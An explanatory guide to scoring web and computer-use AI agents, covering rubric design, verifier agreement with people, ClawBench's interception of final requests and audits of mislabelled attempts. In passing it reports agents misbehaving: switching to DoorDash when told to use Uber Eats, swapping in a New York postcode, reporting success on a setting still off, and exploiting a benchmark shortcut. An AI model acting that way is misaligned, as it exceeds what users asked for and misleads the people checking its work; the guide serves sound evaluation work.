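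The process scores help a developer find the cause of each failure. The blocked agent needs a login, while the other needs to leave optional boxes alone. But process scores are a poor substitute for a success rate. Rosset and colleagues count any process score of 0.8 or higher as a pass, so the attempt with the insurance would pass. An agent that met a login wall on the first page could score 1.00 without showing that it can book a ride.

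### How a bad rubric distorts the score

Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the verifier's improvement during development to better rubrics. A common fault in rubrics was the phantom criterion, a requirement that the user never stated and the task doesn't need. For the ride request, a model might add two points each for reporting the driver's name, the car's number plate and a link to the booking. A perfect attempt that reported none of these would score 10 out of 16, or 0.63, and fail the 0.8 threshold.

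Real rubrics had the same problem. In one task, the agent had to find a concert in Nashville on Eventbrite and then find songs by the performers on Spotify. An early rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. When the rubric included only what was requested, the same attempt scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

Another fault is the cascading penalty, where a rubric punishes one mistake more than once. Suppose the agent wrongly concludes that the Comfort seats five, books it and accurately reports its $46 fare. Under the rubric above, it loses the three points for choosing the car and scores 0.70. If the last two criteria were "request the correct car" and "report the correct car's fare", it would lose their three points as well for the same mistake and score 0.40. The verifier avoids this by judging each criterion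 on whether the agent acted reasonably given the information it had at that step.

The outcome score is 0 whichever rubric the tester uses, because the car is too small. Cascading penalties therefore matter most to a developer who uses process scores to compare failed attempts. Phantom criteria can also lower the success rate if they lead the judge to reject a correct booking.

### How well the verifier agrees with people

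The percentage of matching verdicts can make a poor judge look good. If an agent fails 80 of 100 attempts, a judge that fails every attempt without reading it agrees with people 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching verdicts, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often the judge and the people each pass an attempt. For the judge that fails everything, $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 0.8, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

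To measure their verifier, Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench, which contains 246 attempts by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. Microsoft's annotators labelled 140 of them. Outside annotators managed by Browserbase, a company that provides browsers for agents, labelled the other 106, which come from Online-Mind2Web. At least two people labelled each of these 106 attempts. Both groups judged the process and the outcome separately.

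The table compares outcome verdicts. In each cell, the first figure uses Microsoft's labels and the second uses Browserbase's. The false-positive rate is the share of failed attempts that were judged successful, and the false-negative rate is the share of successful attempts that were judged failed.

| Judge | Model | Kappa | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge | GPT-4o | 0.31 / 0.13 | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
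| WebVoyager judge | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 / 0.36 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 / 0.26 | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

Rosset and colleagues emphasise that their Universal Verifier has a much lower false-positive rate than the WebVoyager judge, at least 45%, and WebJudge, at least 22%. Those two figures come from running the judges on their original, older models. With GPT-5.2, both judges pass far fewer failed attempts but reject more successful ones. The Universal Verifier still has the highest kappa, so its design does help, but the newer model accounts for much of the drop in false positives.

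The judge also rejects nearly a third of successful attempts. If an agent booked the right ride in 60 of 100 attempts, a judge with the error rates measured on Microsoft's labels would report a success rate of about 41%.

The same developers built the verifier and the benchmark, so the results are weaker evidence than an independent test would provide. Microsoft's annotators followed the same principles that the developers had built into the verifier. The developers also used those 140 attempts repeatedly while improving the verifier, so it may do worse on new ones.

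The Browserbase annotators first judged each attempt on their own, then could change their labels after seeing the verifier's verdict. The table uses these later labels. Against the initial labels, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39 and it rejected 62% of the successful attempts, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.57. The paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as people agree with each other therefore holds only for the later labels.

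Some of the changes were probably corrections. One annotator had approved an attempt to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met certain conditions, because the agent had set all the right filters, but the verifier identified a cheaper car in the results. A judge that can detect this would also detect an agent booking the $98 Black SUV when the $57 XL was on the same page. But annotators may also have deferred to a confident explanation. Of the 34 outcome verdicts they changed, 31 went from success to failure, in line with the verifier. The low false-positive rate is the more trustworthy finding because it barely changed, from 5% before they saw the verdicts to 4% afterwards.

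Rosset and colleagues also applied their Universal Verifier to existing benchmarks. Both judges graded the same attempts, so differences in the success rate come from the judge. An agent using GPT-5 succeeded in 90.6% of WebVoyager tasks according to the benchmark's own judge, and in 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier. For Fara-7B, the figures were 74.6% and 37.9%. The true rates probably lie in between, because WebVoyager's judge passes too many failures and the Universal Verifier rejects too many successes.

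### Having an AI agent design the verifier

One expert spent three weeks refining the Universal Verifier's code and prompts, which run to about 3,000 and 2,000 lines. Rosset and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could do this work. They deleted the prompts, kept the code and gave the design principles to Claude Code, a programming agent running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had to raise kappa on the 140 attempts, and the system undid any change that increased false positives.

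After about a day, the agent's verifier had levelled off at a kappa of around 0.55, compared with about 0.7 for the expert's. The agent mostly adjusted thresholds and wording to fix individual errors. The expert had found broader rules, such as separating trivial faults from those that ruin the result, and these produced the largest gains.

The agent did better when it started from the expert's finished verifier, which it improved further. Its most effective change was to pass the process score to the step that decides the outcome. If an attempt had earned at least 95% of the points, the model had to identify a specific serious fault before marking it as failed.

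It's hard to know how much of that later improvement was real. Kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 across runs with identical prompts, and the agent was optimising for attempts that the expert had already used. A tester who has a model rewrite a judge's prompt should set aside some labelled attempts that neither the tester nor the model can use to tune it.

### Judges that inspect the site

A judge that reads only the trajectory can miss a double booking. Some newer judges can check for one by opening the list of upcoming trips, as a person would. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such judges, instructs them to check the environment's current state and confirm that the expected changes exist.

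*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes VAGEN, a judge that starts with the evidence that is easiest to check. It first reads a summary of the agent's actions and the last screenshot. If these don't show whether the agent succeeded, it looks at earlier screenshots that seem relevant. If those aren't enough either, it operates the computer itself. To verify that an agent has bought a book, for example, VAGEN can open the shop's order page.

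Another VAGEN example resembles a missing ride booking. An agent had to turn on the "Do Not Disturb" setting on a computer. It clicked the switch and reported success after the menu closed. The final screenshot showed only the desktop, so a judge reading the record couldn't tell whether the click had worked. VAGEN opened the menu again and found the switch still off.

On 361 desktop tasks attempted by an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5, VAGEN matched human verdicts 92.9% of the time, compared with 84.7% for the best judge that only read the record. VAGEN's inspection took an average of 17.4 steps, while the agent's own attempt took 28.5. Cui and colleagues tested VAGEN on desktop and Android tasks but not on live websites.

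*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge from Google and the University of Hong Kong that can also read files and databases. Before writing its rubric, the judge explores the environment to learn where the relevant information is. Rosset and colleagues don't let their model see the attempt at that stage, because it might tailor the criteria to the agent. To guard against this, every mandatory requirement in VeriCUA must follow from the user's request. The judge can use what it finds in the environment to interpret a requirement or locate the evidence for it, but not to add a new one.

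VeriCUA then chooses checks for each requirement, using either the screen or code. The judge may use the agent's completion signal to decide where to look, but not to confirm a requirement. When the judge has access to the machine, it can confirm a requirement with one reading of lasting data, such as a saved file. To reject one, it needs two separate checks that agree. If the evidence is inconclusive, the judge abstains.

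VeriCUA's requirements also cover exact numbers. In one task, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three. The other two judges in the comparison passed the attempt, but VeriCUA found the extra recordings and failed it. The same kind of check would catch a double booking on a ride site where VeriCUA could read the stored trips.

| Environment | False-positive rate, simple judge | False-positive rate, VeriCUA | Attempts VeriCUA decided |
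|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 5.4% | 70% |

Sun and colleagues count abstentions as failures in these rates. The simple judge saw only the instruction and the final screenshot, so it was a weak baseline. On recorded attempts at WebArena tasks, where VeriCUA couldn't inspect the site, VeriCUA matched the official checks on 82.7% of attempts, compared with 81.3% for the best of the other judges. Most of its advantage therefore seems to depend on access to the environment, which a tester doesn't have on Uber's live site.

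VeriCUA used between 150,000 and 208,000 tokens to check each recorded WebArena attempt, while three simpler judges together used at most 61,000. When VeriCUA had direct access to a phone, a check took about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds. A tester with 100 ride attempts could manage this, but the tokens and time would add up for a developer training an agent on many thousands.

If the site's data is available, the tester can combine a judge like this with a state check. In *WebHarbor*, the scoring code runs first, and then a judge runs in the same sandbox, where it can read the starting and final databases and the scoring code. It can label the attempt a success, a failure, or impossible because of a fault in the site. Its verdict can't change the code's result, but if the two disagree, the tester has a reason to look at the attempt. On a replica of a ride-booking site, the code could count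 the bookings while the judge checked the final message for misleading statements.

### How an inspection can change the evidence

A judge that can operate a website can also alter it. On the page of upcoming trips, one wrong click could cancel the XL or book another. The judge might then report a failure that it caused.

In VAGEN's read-only mode, the prompt forbids the judge from actions such as creating files or buying items, and another model call checks for violations. This reduces the risk of a harmful click but doesn't eliminate it, and Cui and colleagues recommend running the judge in a sandbox with limited permissions. VeriCUA has stricter controls, which limit its judge to a fixed list of reading commands and use software to compare the relevant data before and after the inspection. Reading the clipboard still disturbs the screen, so that command runs last.

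Saving a copy of the final state gives further protection. In the phone tests, Sun and colleagues saved a snapshot after each attempt, which they could restore in about 15 seconds, and started every check from the same data. *VeriCUA* (2026), a different paper with the same short name, on learned verification, repeats the agent's actions to create a fresh starting point for each trial. For a ride booking, repeating the actions is safe only on a replica.

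On Udriver, a tester can save the browser's stored data when the agent stops, load it into a second browser and let the judge inspect the copy, so that nothing the judge clicks changes the original record. On the live site the tester can't make such a copy, so the harness should let the judge open and scroll through the list of trips, and block every other action.

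## Testing on live websites without completing the purchase

A judge can score an attempt on Uber's live site, but the tester still has to decide whether to let the agent press the button that requests the ride. Pressing it orders a real ride that the tester can't repeat under the same conditions. Stopping every agent on the review page leaves that final step untested, and some agents fill in everything correctly but never request the ride.

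*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) lets the agent press the button, then blocks the message that the browser sends to the site. The benchmark has 153 everyday tasks, such as ordering food, booking travel and applying for jobs, on 144 live websites.

### How the interceptor works

When a passenger presses "Request ride", the browser sends an HTTP request to the site's server. The request has an address, a method (usually POST when sending data) and often a body with the ride details. The site can't book the ride until this request arrives.

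To prepare a ClawBench task, a person completes it in the same kind of browser the agents will use and identifies the request that would make the result irreversible. The task file stores a rule for recognising that request. For TaskRabbit, where people hire help for odd jobs, the rule in NAIL Group's *ClawBench* dataset matches a POST request to either of two addresses, one for creating a job and one for confirming a booking. A rule can also require particular fields in the request body.

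During an attempt, the harness monitors the browser's outgoing requests. If a request matches the rule, the harness saves a copy, blocks the request and ends the attempt. All earlier requests reach the site, so the agent has to deal with its real login pages, error messages and bot detection.

When people performed the tasks, the interceptor blocked every final request they reached and did not block any ordinary navigation. Zhang and colleagues also examined 177,687 other requests that used methods that can change data. Only 464 contained words such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment", and none of those had an irreversible effect.

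The rule blocks only the request it specifies. Some agents that had to order on Uber Eats switched to DoorDash, and a rule written for Uber wouldn't stop an agent from booking a Lyft. So a tester should restrict the browser to the ride site and the services it depends on, and save a card that can't be charged.

The researchers left out tasks that had more than one irreversible step or required a government ID or a code sent to a phone. They also excluded payments they couldn't safely intercept and paid subscriptions. The scores therefore apply to tasks that are unusually easy to test safely, and a ride site with a compulsory phone check might not have qualified.

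### Judging the attempt against a person's

ClawBench keeps five recordings of each attempt.

| Recording | What it could show about the ride |
|---|---|
| Video of the session | Whether the fares changed while the agent was choosing |
| Screenshots of each action | The seats and fares of the four cars |
| HTTP traffic | What the agent's clicks sent to the site |
| The agent's messages | Whether it knew that the Comfort seats four |
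| Browser actions | Whether it pressed the request button |

The person who prepared the task leaves the same kinds of recordings, which serve as a reference. In the paper's scoring method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the instruction, both sets of recordings and any blocked request, then decides whether the agent passed. The agent can take a different route from the person as long as it reaches an equivalent result.

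The judge passes an agent if the interceptor stops it after it has done everything correctly, or if it completes every step before a phone check. When a task requires payment, the agent must enter a fake card and press the payment button, even though the payment will fail. An agent that can't solve a CAPTCHA fails.

These allowances affect many of the passes. The paper's eight models made 1,224 attempts and passed about 215 of them, but the interceptor captured only 111 requests, so at least 104 passes, almost half, depend entirely on the judge's reading of the other recordings.

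The judge agreed with a human reviewer on 93.5% of Sonnet 4.6's attempts and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's. The second figure is misleading. The judge passed 10 of GPT-5.4's 153 attempts, the reviewer passed 13, and they disagreed on 23, so unless one of the published figures is wrong, they passed none of the same attempts. Cohen's kappa is about −0.08 for GPT-5.4, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.85 for Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4's total score may still be roughly right, but a developer couldn't use the judge's verdicts to find out which tasks it had completed.

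### Judging the request and its contents

The project later added a second set of 130 tasks on 63 platforms, with a scoring rule in two stages. First, code checks whether the agent's final request matches the expected address and method, plus any required fields. If it does, a language model compares the contents of the request with the user's instruction. The attempt earns the reward only if it passes both stages:

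$$\text{reward} = \text{intercepted} \times \text{accepted}$$

Each factor is 0 or 1. The first stage needs no judgement and gives the same answer every time, but it can accept a request that doesn't complete anything. In one attempt from the first task set, Sonnet 4.6 had to buy a cleanser and a serum from Soko Glam, a skincare shop. It put both in the basket and began typing the delivery address. The shop's checkout software then sent a draft order with the street, city and phone number still empty. The draft matched the rule, so a test that looked only for a match would have passed the agent.

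Zhang and colleagues describe this failure as reluctance to commit to the purchase. But the recording stops halfway through a street name, after less than three minutes, and the attempt ends whenever the interceptor's rule is triggered. The interceptor may well have cut off an agent that was about to finish. A ride site could cause the same problem if it sent a draft booking whenever the passenger changed the form. A tester can catch this by going through a complete booking by hand and checking that only the last click triggers the rule.

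### The ride request with an interceptor

Suppose the agent selects the XL and presses the request button. The harness might capture this, with invented field names:

```
POST /rides/request
  car:          XL
  pickup:       100 Market Street, San Francisco
  destination:  San Francisco Airport
  pickupTime:   2026-03-04 08:30, San Francisco time
  quotedFare:   57.00 USD
  quoteId:      q-81f2
  payment:      card ending 4242
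```

The judge should check the car, the pickup and drop-off locations, the date and time, and the fare. Fares on a live site can change, so the expected answer has to be a rule, such as "the cheapest car with at least five seats on the list the agent saw", rather than a fixed answer like "XL, $57". If demand pushes the XL to $110 while the Black SUV stays at $98, the agent should choose the SUV. The screenshots have to show the list the agent saw. The harness also has to work out the date of "tomorrow" when each attempt begins.

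A real site might send only the `quoteId` and keep the car and fare on its server. The captured request would then look much the same for an XL and a Comfort. To tell them apart, the judge would need the screenshot of the review page or the earlier request in which the agent selected the car.

Even a complete and correct request doesn't show that the passenger would get a ride. The card might be refused, no driver might be available, or the site might ask the passenger to accept a fare that has risen to $71. These problems would appear only after the server received the request, which doesn't happen in the test.

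The server might also reject the request as incomplete. When Sonnet 4.6 tried to order from McDonald's on DoorDash, it stated that both items in its basket were correct, but the request it sent lacked the basket's ID. The task's rule required that field, so the harness detected the error. If the rule had specified only a URL and a method, the request would have matched.

Because ClawBench ends the attempt at the first match, it also misses double bookings and the fare report. A tester could have the harness answer the blocked request with a made-up confirmation page, but an unconvincing page might confuse the agent. It is simpler to test the fare report, double bookings and failed bookings on a replica, and use the live site to check whether the agent can get as far as a correct request.

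### Results on the first task set

In the paper, all eight models ran in the same agent software, OpenClaw, and Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score at 33.3%. The project later ran some of the models in different software, Hermes, and NAIL Group's *ClawBench* documentation lists the new scores.

| Model | All 153 tasks, OpenClaw | 13 travel tasks, OpenClaw | All 153 tasks, Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 61.4% |
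| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 23.1% | 56.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 30.8% | – |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 0.0% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 30.8% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 7.7% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 15.4% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 7.7% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 0.0% | – |

GPT-5.4's score nearly quadrupled. In OpenClaw, the model had often given up almost immediately, with a median of four browser commands per attempt, so its first score is a poor measure of how well it can use a website. Some of the difference may also have come from changes to the websites between the two sets of runs.

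Sonnet 4.6 did best on finance and academic tasks (50.0% each) and on daily tasks such as shopping and food delivery (44.2%). It did worst on software development (11.1%). The travel tasks are the most similar to booking a ride, but their scores are too imprecise to rank the models. The best score is 4 out of 13, and Sonnet 4.6 has three completed travel tasks in one of the paper's breakdowns but two in another.

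All eight models failed 68 of the 153 tasks, and at least one model failed each of the others. Zhang and colleagues read a sample of 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failures and gave some of them more than one cause. Bot detection stopped the agent in eight. In seven, the agent did most of the task but never submitted the result. It got stuck at a login or sign-up page in five and chose the wrong version of a product in four.

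These scores are now old. A September article, 机器之心's *33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车，ClawBench 把 AI agent 打回原形* (2026), still led with the 33% figure, although NAIL Group had already listed higher scores. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reported scores of 98% for the best models on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Those tasks don't involve purchases, but the models are much newer than the ones in the table and would probably do better on ClawBench.

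### Why so many matching requests were rejected

In May 2026, the top entry on TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard for the second task set had 63 of 130 attempts (48.46%) end with a matching request, which was intercepted. The judge accepted 24 of the 130 (18.46%). The entry is labelled Owl Alpha, running in OpenClaw. This is probably a mistake, because NAIL Group gives the same figures for GLM-5.1 in Hermes and lists Owl Alpha separately, with 14.6% intercepted and 4.6% accepted.

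Later results suggest that errors in what the agent entered explain only part of this 39-request gap. NAIL Group had the judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, score the requests under two sets of instructions. The lenient instructions accept a request unless something in it contradicts the user's instruction, and the strict ones also reject anything ambiguous. These are the four best results in the latest available leaderboard, which is in the documentation for version 0.6.0 of the software.

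| Model, all in Hermes | Intercepted | Accepted, lenient | Accepted, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.6% | 44.6% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 48.5% | 34.6% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 35.4% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.9% | 33.9% | 12.3% |

For GLM-5.1, the lenient judge accepted 45 of the 63 matching requests and the strict judge accepted 23. If the lenient judge accepted every request that the strict judge did, then 18 requests contradicted the instruction and 22 were ambiguous. The May figure of 24 is close to the strict result, so more than half of the gap probably came from requests that contained too little information to judge. A ride request containing only a `quoteId` would fall into this group.

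For a purchase, it makes sense to use the strict figure as the number of confirmed successes and have someone check the ambiguous attempts against the screenshots. The ranking also depends on the column used for sorting. TIGER-Lab sorts by interceptions, which puts GLM-5.1 ahead of GPT-5.5. NAIL Group's *ClawBench Leaderboard* sorts by accepted requests, which puts GPT-5.5 ahead by one task under the lenient judge.

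GLM-5.1 was also tested with OpenClaw on the same 130 tasks, and no requests were intercepted. A drop from 63 matching requests to none looks more like a setup fault than a difference in ability, so a tester who gets such a result should watch a few recordings before publishing it.

### Getting access to the site

Bot detection stopped agents on several of the ClawBench sites, including Instacart, Zillow and the car-rental company Sixt. The agents were easy to recognise because they left only 3 to 16 milliseconds between keystrokes, compared with 191 to 271 for people, and didn't move the mouse across the page.

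ClawBench requires agents to try to solve any CAPTCHA they meet, although Zhang and colleagues also say that their materials are not meant for getting around such systems. A company testing a ride agent may prefer that the agent ask the passenger for help. If so, the company should include this in its scoring rules, or the test will reward agents for trying to solve the CAPTCHA themselves.

Each ClawBench attempt starts with an empty browser profile, an invented user and a new email address, so the agent often has to register before it can reach the form. For the ride request, this would mostly test the sign-up process. The tester can instead create a dedicated account, verify its phone number by hand and log in before the agent takes over. The account still needs a payment method that the site accepts but can't charge for a ride. If the request button doesn't appear without a working card,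 the tester can't safely rely on the interceptor alone and should use a replica.

The invented user's location can also affect the result. Alex Green lives in Toronto, but one task asks for car insurance quotes from Insurify, which serves only the United States. Qwen 3.5 replaced the Canadian postcode with one in New York, and the judge passed the attempt. A real user in Toronto would have received quotes for the wrong city. A ride test should keep the browser's location, language and currency the same across attempts and save the full price list from each one, because two passengers may see different fares for the same car.

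An intercepted booking is still automated use of someone else's website. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to respect each site's policies and keep traffic low. A tester should read the ride company's terms before creating an account under an invented name, and ask for permission if the terms forbid automated access.

### When the harness can't recognise the final request

In some ClawBench tasks, the agent can never send the final request because it has no valid card. The rule for these tasks contains a placeholder that matches nothing, so the judge has to rely on the recordings. NAIL Group's walkthrough of an Uber Eats order describes the interceptor catching the click on "Place Order", but the rule printed above it is one of these placeholders, so the order would go through if the agent had a working card. Tasks with these placeholders could also never earn a reward under the two-stage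 rule.

Other sites send many kinds of request to a single address, so the address and method don't distinguish a fare lookup from a booking. The rule then has to check part of the request body, such as the name of the operation. If the tester can't find a reliable difference, the task isn't suitable for live testing.

If the ride company redesigns its site and moves its booking requests to a new address, the harness's rule will no longer match them. A correct attempt will then look like a failure and may also order a real car.

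### Separating a blocked agent from a failing one

ClawBench assigns each attempt a code for what ended it: an interception, five minutes without any action, the 30-minute time limit, the agent's own decision to quit, or an unknown error. These codes don't identify the underlying cause of a failure. When GLM-5 couldn't get past Zillow's bot detection, it moved to another rental site, typed a search and went idle. That attempt has the same code as one in which an agent got lost on a working page and went idle.

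To find the cause, a tester can make two extra runs on the same day as the agent's attempts. In one, a person books the XL with the interceptor on. In the other, a fixed script opens the site in the agent's browser, enters both addresses and stops at the list of cars.

| Person | Script | Agent | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't finish | Any result | Any result | The site or the task is broken |
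| Finishes | Blocked | Blocked | The site rejects the automated browser |
| Finishes | Reaches the list | Blocked | Something the agent did may have triggered the block |
| Finishes | Reaches the list | Reaches the list but sends no correct request | The agent failed |

Bot detection can vary from one visit to the next, so the tester should run the script several times before blaming the agent.

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, the site blocks 30 and the agent sends a correct request in 42. Its success rate is 42% overall and 60% among the attempts that weren't blocked. The overall rate is closer to what a passenger would experience. The rate among unblocked attempts is more useful for improving how the agent handles the form, but it can overstate how well the agent performs if its own behaviour causes the blocks.

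### Retiring stale tasks

A live task needs regular maintenance. The following schedule would suit a small test that runs every month.

| When | What the tester does | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Before each batch of attempts | A person books the ride with the interceptor on, using a card that can't pay | Postpone the batch and repair the task |
| After each batch | The person repeats the booking | Discard the attempts, because the site may have changed partway through |
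| Every three months | Review the site's terms, login process and final request | Repair the task or retire it |

A repaired task needs a new version number, a new reference run and a new set of attempts from every agent in the comparison. Agents should also take turns within a batch, so that a change to the site affects them all.

The tester should retire a task after two failed repairs in a row. The tester should retire it immediately if the site starts requiring an identity check that the test account can't pass, forbids automated access, or makes the final request impossible to recognise.

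## Measuring how often the verdict is wrong and reporting the score

A tester can catch the worst faults in the scoring without reading any attempts, by running an agent that does nothing and a script that carries out the correct solution. Finding the rest requires people to label a sample of attempts by hand.

### An agent that does nothing

An agent that does nothing should fail every task. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested such an agent on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that includes booking and changing flights. It returned empty responses and passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The tasks it passed were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the scoring code passed any attempt that left the database unchanged.

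Running the do-nothing agent on the impossible version of the ride request tests whether the scoring code checks the agent's explanation as well as the absence of a booking.

Another useful test is to run an agent that gives every possible answer. On τ-bench, an agent that printed the whole database passed another 2% of the airline tasks, because the code only checked that the reply contained the expected text. A ride agent could pass such a check by writing "The fare is $38, $46, $57 or $98".

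### A script that knows the answer

A script that books the XL and reports $57 should score 1. If it doesn't, the task or the scoring code is broken. The tester should write a second script that reaches the same result differently, for example by picking the address from the list of suggestions and reporting "$57.00".

On a replica, these scripts can run before every batch of attempts. Without them, broken tasks can lower an agent's score. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, which lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points.

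Both tests come from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues compiled from known faults in agent benchmarks. For tasks that change stored data, such as bookings, the check must accept every final state that counts as success, cover data that should have stayed the same, and require a result that a trivial or random change is unlikely to produce. The eight conditions for the ride meet the last two requirements, but they meet the first only if the tester has listed enough spellings of the address.

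The checklist also recommends looking for odd results in a trial run. If every agent fails an easy task, the task may be impossible. If agents pass a hard one surprisingly often, they may have found a shortcut. While revising CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the researchers noticed that agents kept succeeding at one kind of attack. The agents could reach the target server directly instead of making the web application contact it, as they were supposed to.

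Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their scoring, and the reports for all ten left out something important.

### Labelling a sample by hand

A scorer can pass both tests and still misjudge ordinary attempts. The tester finds out how often this happens by comparing the scorer's verdicts with people's.

1. **Sample.** Draw attempts at random from both the passes and the failures, and include every agent and every type of task.
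2. **Label blind.** At least two people judge each attempt from the request, the screenshots, the stored record and the final message. They don't see the scorer's verdict, the agent's name or each other's labels.
3. **Measure agreement.** Calculate Cohen's kappa between the people before comparing them with the scorer. If they often disagree, the request is probably ambiguous.
4. **Sort the errors.** For each verdict that people overturn, decide whether it was a false positive, a false negative or a broken task.
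5. **Repair.** Fix the cause and rescore all the saved attempts.
6. **Repeat.** Draw a new sample, because the repaired scorer will naturally do well on the attempts that exposed its mistakes.

| What people find | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | The scorer passed a double booking | Count the active trips |
| False negative | The scorer rejected "100 Market St" | Normalise the address |
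| Broken task | The site had no XL at 8:30 | Correct the site's data and run the task again |
| Not enough evidence | The harness didn't save the stored record | Save it in future attempts |

Rosset and colleagues went through 32 rounds of repairs with CUAVerifierBench, but reused the same attempts instead of drawing new ones.

Suppose the scorer has judged 1,000 ride attempts and passed 500. People label 100 of the passes and 100 of the failures, and overturn 10 of the passes and 20 of the failures. At those rates, about 50 of the 500 passes and 100 of the 500 failures are wrong. The agent therefore succeeded in about 450 + 100 = 550 attempts, or 55% instead of the scorer's 50%.

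The same counts give the scorer's error rates. It passed 50 of the 450 attempts that really failed, a false-positive rate of 11%, and rejected 100 of the 550 that really succeeded, a false-negative rate of 18%. These rates differ from the 10% of passes and 20% of failures that people overturned because the error rates are shares of the real outcomes rather than of the scorer's verdicts.

Labelling 100 passes gives only a rough estimate of the share that are wrong. If people overturn 10 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 17%.

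### AgentRewardBench: 1,302 labelled attempts

According to Rosset and colleagues, AgentRewardBench (2025) tested model judges against expert labels for 1,302 attempts at tasks from five web benchmarks, by agents built on four models. The experts agreed with each other 89.3% of the time. No model judge exceeded 70% precision, meaning that at least 30% of the attempts each judge passed had actually failed. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks tended to make the opposite mistake, rejecting attempts that had succeeded.

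A judge's precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a judge passes 10% of failed attempts and rejects 20% of successful ones. If the agent succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, the judge passes 16 successes and 8 failures, so its precision is 67%. If the agent succeeds in 80, the judge passes 64 successes and 2 failures, so its precision is 97%. The agents in AgentRewardBench used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which failed many of the tasks. The 70% ceiling may therefore not apply to a judge that scores current agents, even if the judge is no better.

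### The audit of 150 recorded failures

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, separately labelled all 150. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of them without seeing the models' labels. These were the 74 on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of the failure, and 30 on which they had agreed. Only the models labelled the other 46.

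Of the 150 verdicts, 23 were wrong (15.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%). Sixteen were false negatives and seven came from broken tasks.

| Benchmark | Failures examined | False negatives | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
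| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench (questions on the open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

The kind of error varied with how each benchmark checks its tasks. WebArena's text matching rejected correct answers, such as an accurate list of the five forum posts that recommended a single book. On AssistantBench, agents ran into dead search engines and CAPTCHAs. The audit found no errors on WorkArena, which checks records and fields in the business software, much as a state check on a ride site would read the bookings. But it covered only 24 attempts there, so the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%.

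The total also depends on who labels the attempts. On the 104 attempts that everyone reviewed, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% according to Claude to 20.2% according to one of the human groups. The two human groups agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.59. That is lower than it would be on a random sample, because the 104 included every attempt on which the models disagreed.

An auditor without screenshots would miss many of these errors. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 false negatives instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10.

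Because the audit sampled only recorded failures, it can't estimate false positives or give the false-negative rate. The 16 false negatives are 10.7% of the recorded failures, but the false-negative rate is the share of real successes that were recorded as failures. If a benchmark had passed 20 of 100 attempts, all correctly, 10.7% of the 80 failures would be about 9 missed successes out of 29 real ones, a false-negative rate of roughly 30%. If it had passed 80, all correctly, the same 10.7% would give a rate of only about 3%.

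The audit also took 93 of its 150 attempts from AgentRewardBench, so the two aren't fully independent. Together they are good evidence that rule-based checks reject some correct work, but two separate samples would be stronger evidence.

WebArena also marks some failed tasks as completed. Zhu and colleagues found that its loose text matching and its model judge, which accepted an empty reply on some impossible tasks, inflated agents' scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. A tester who investigates only the failures that developers complain about will miss these errors, and every repair will raise the scores.

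### How errors shift a score

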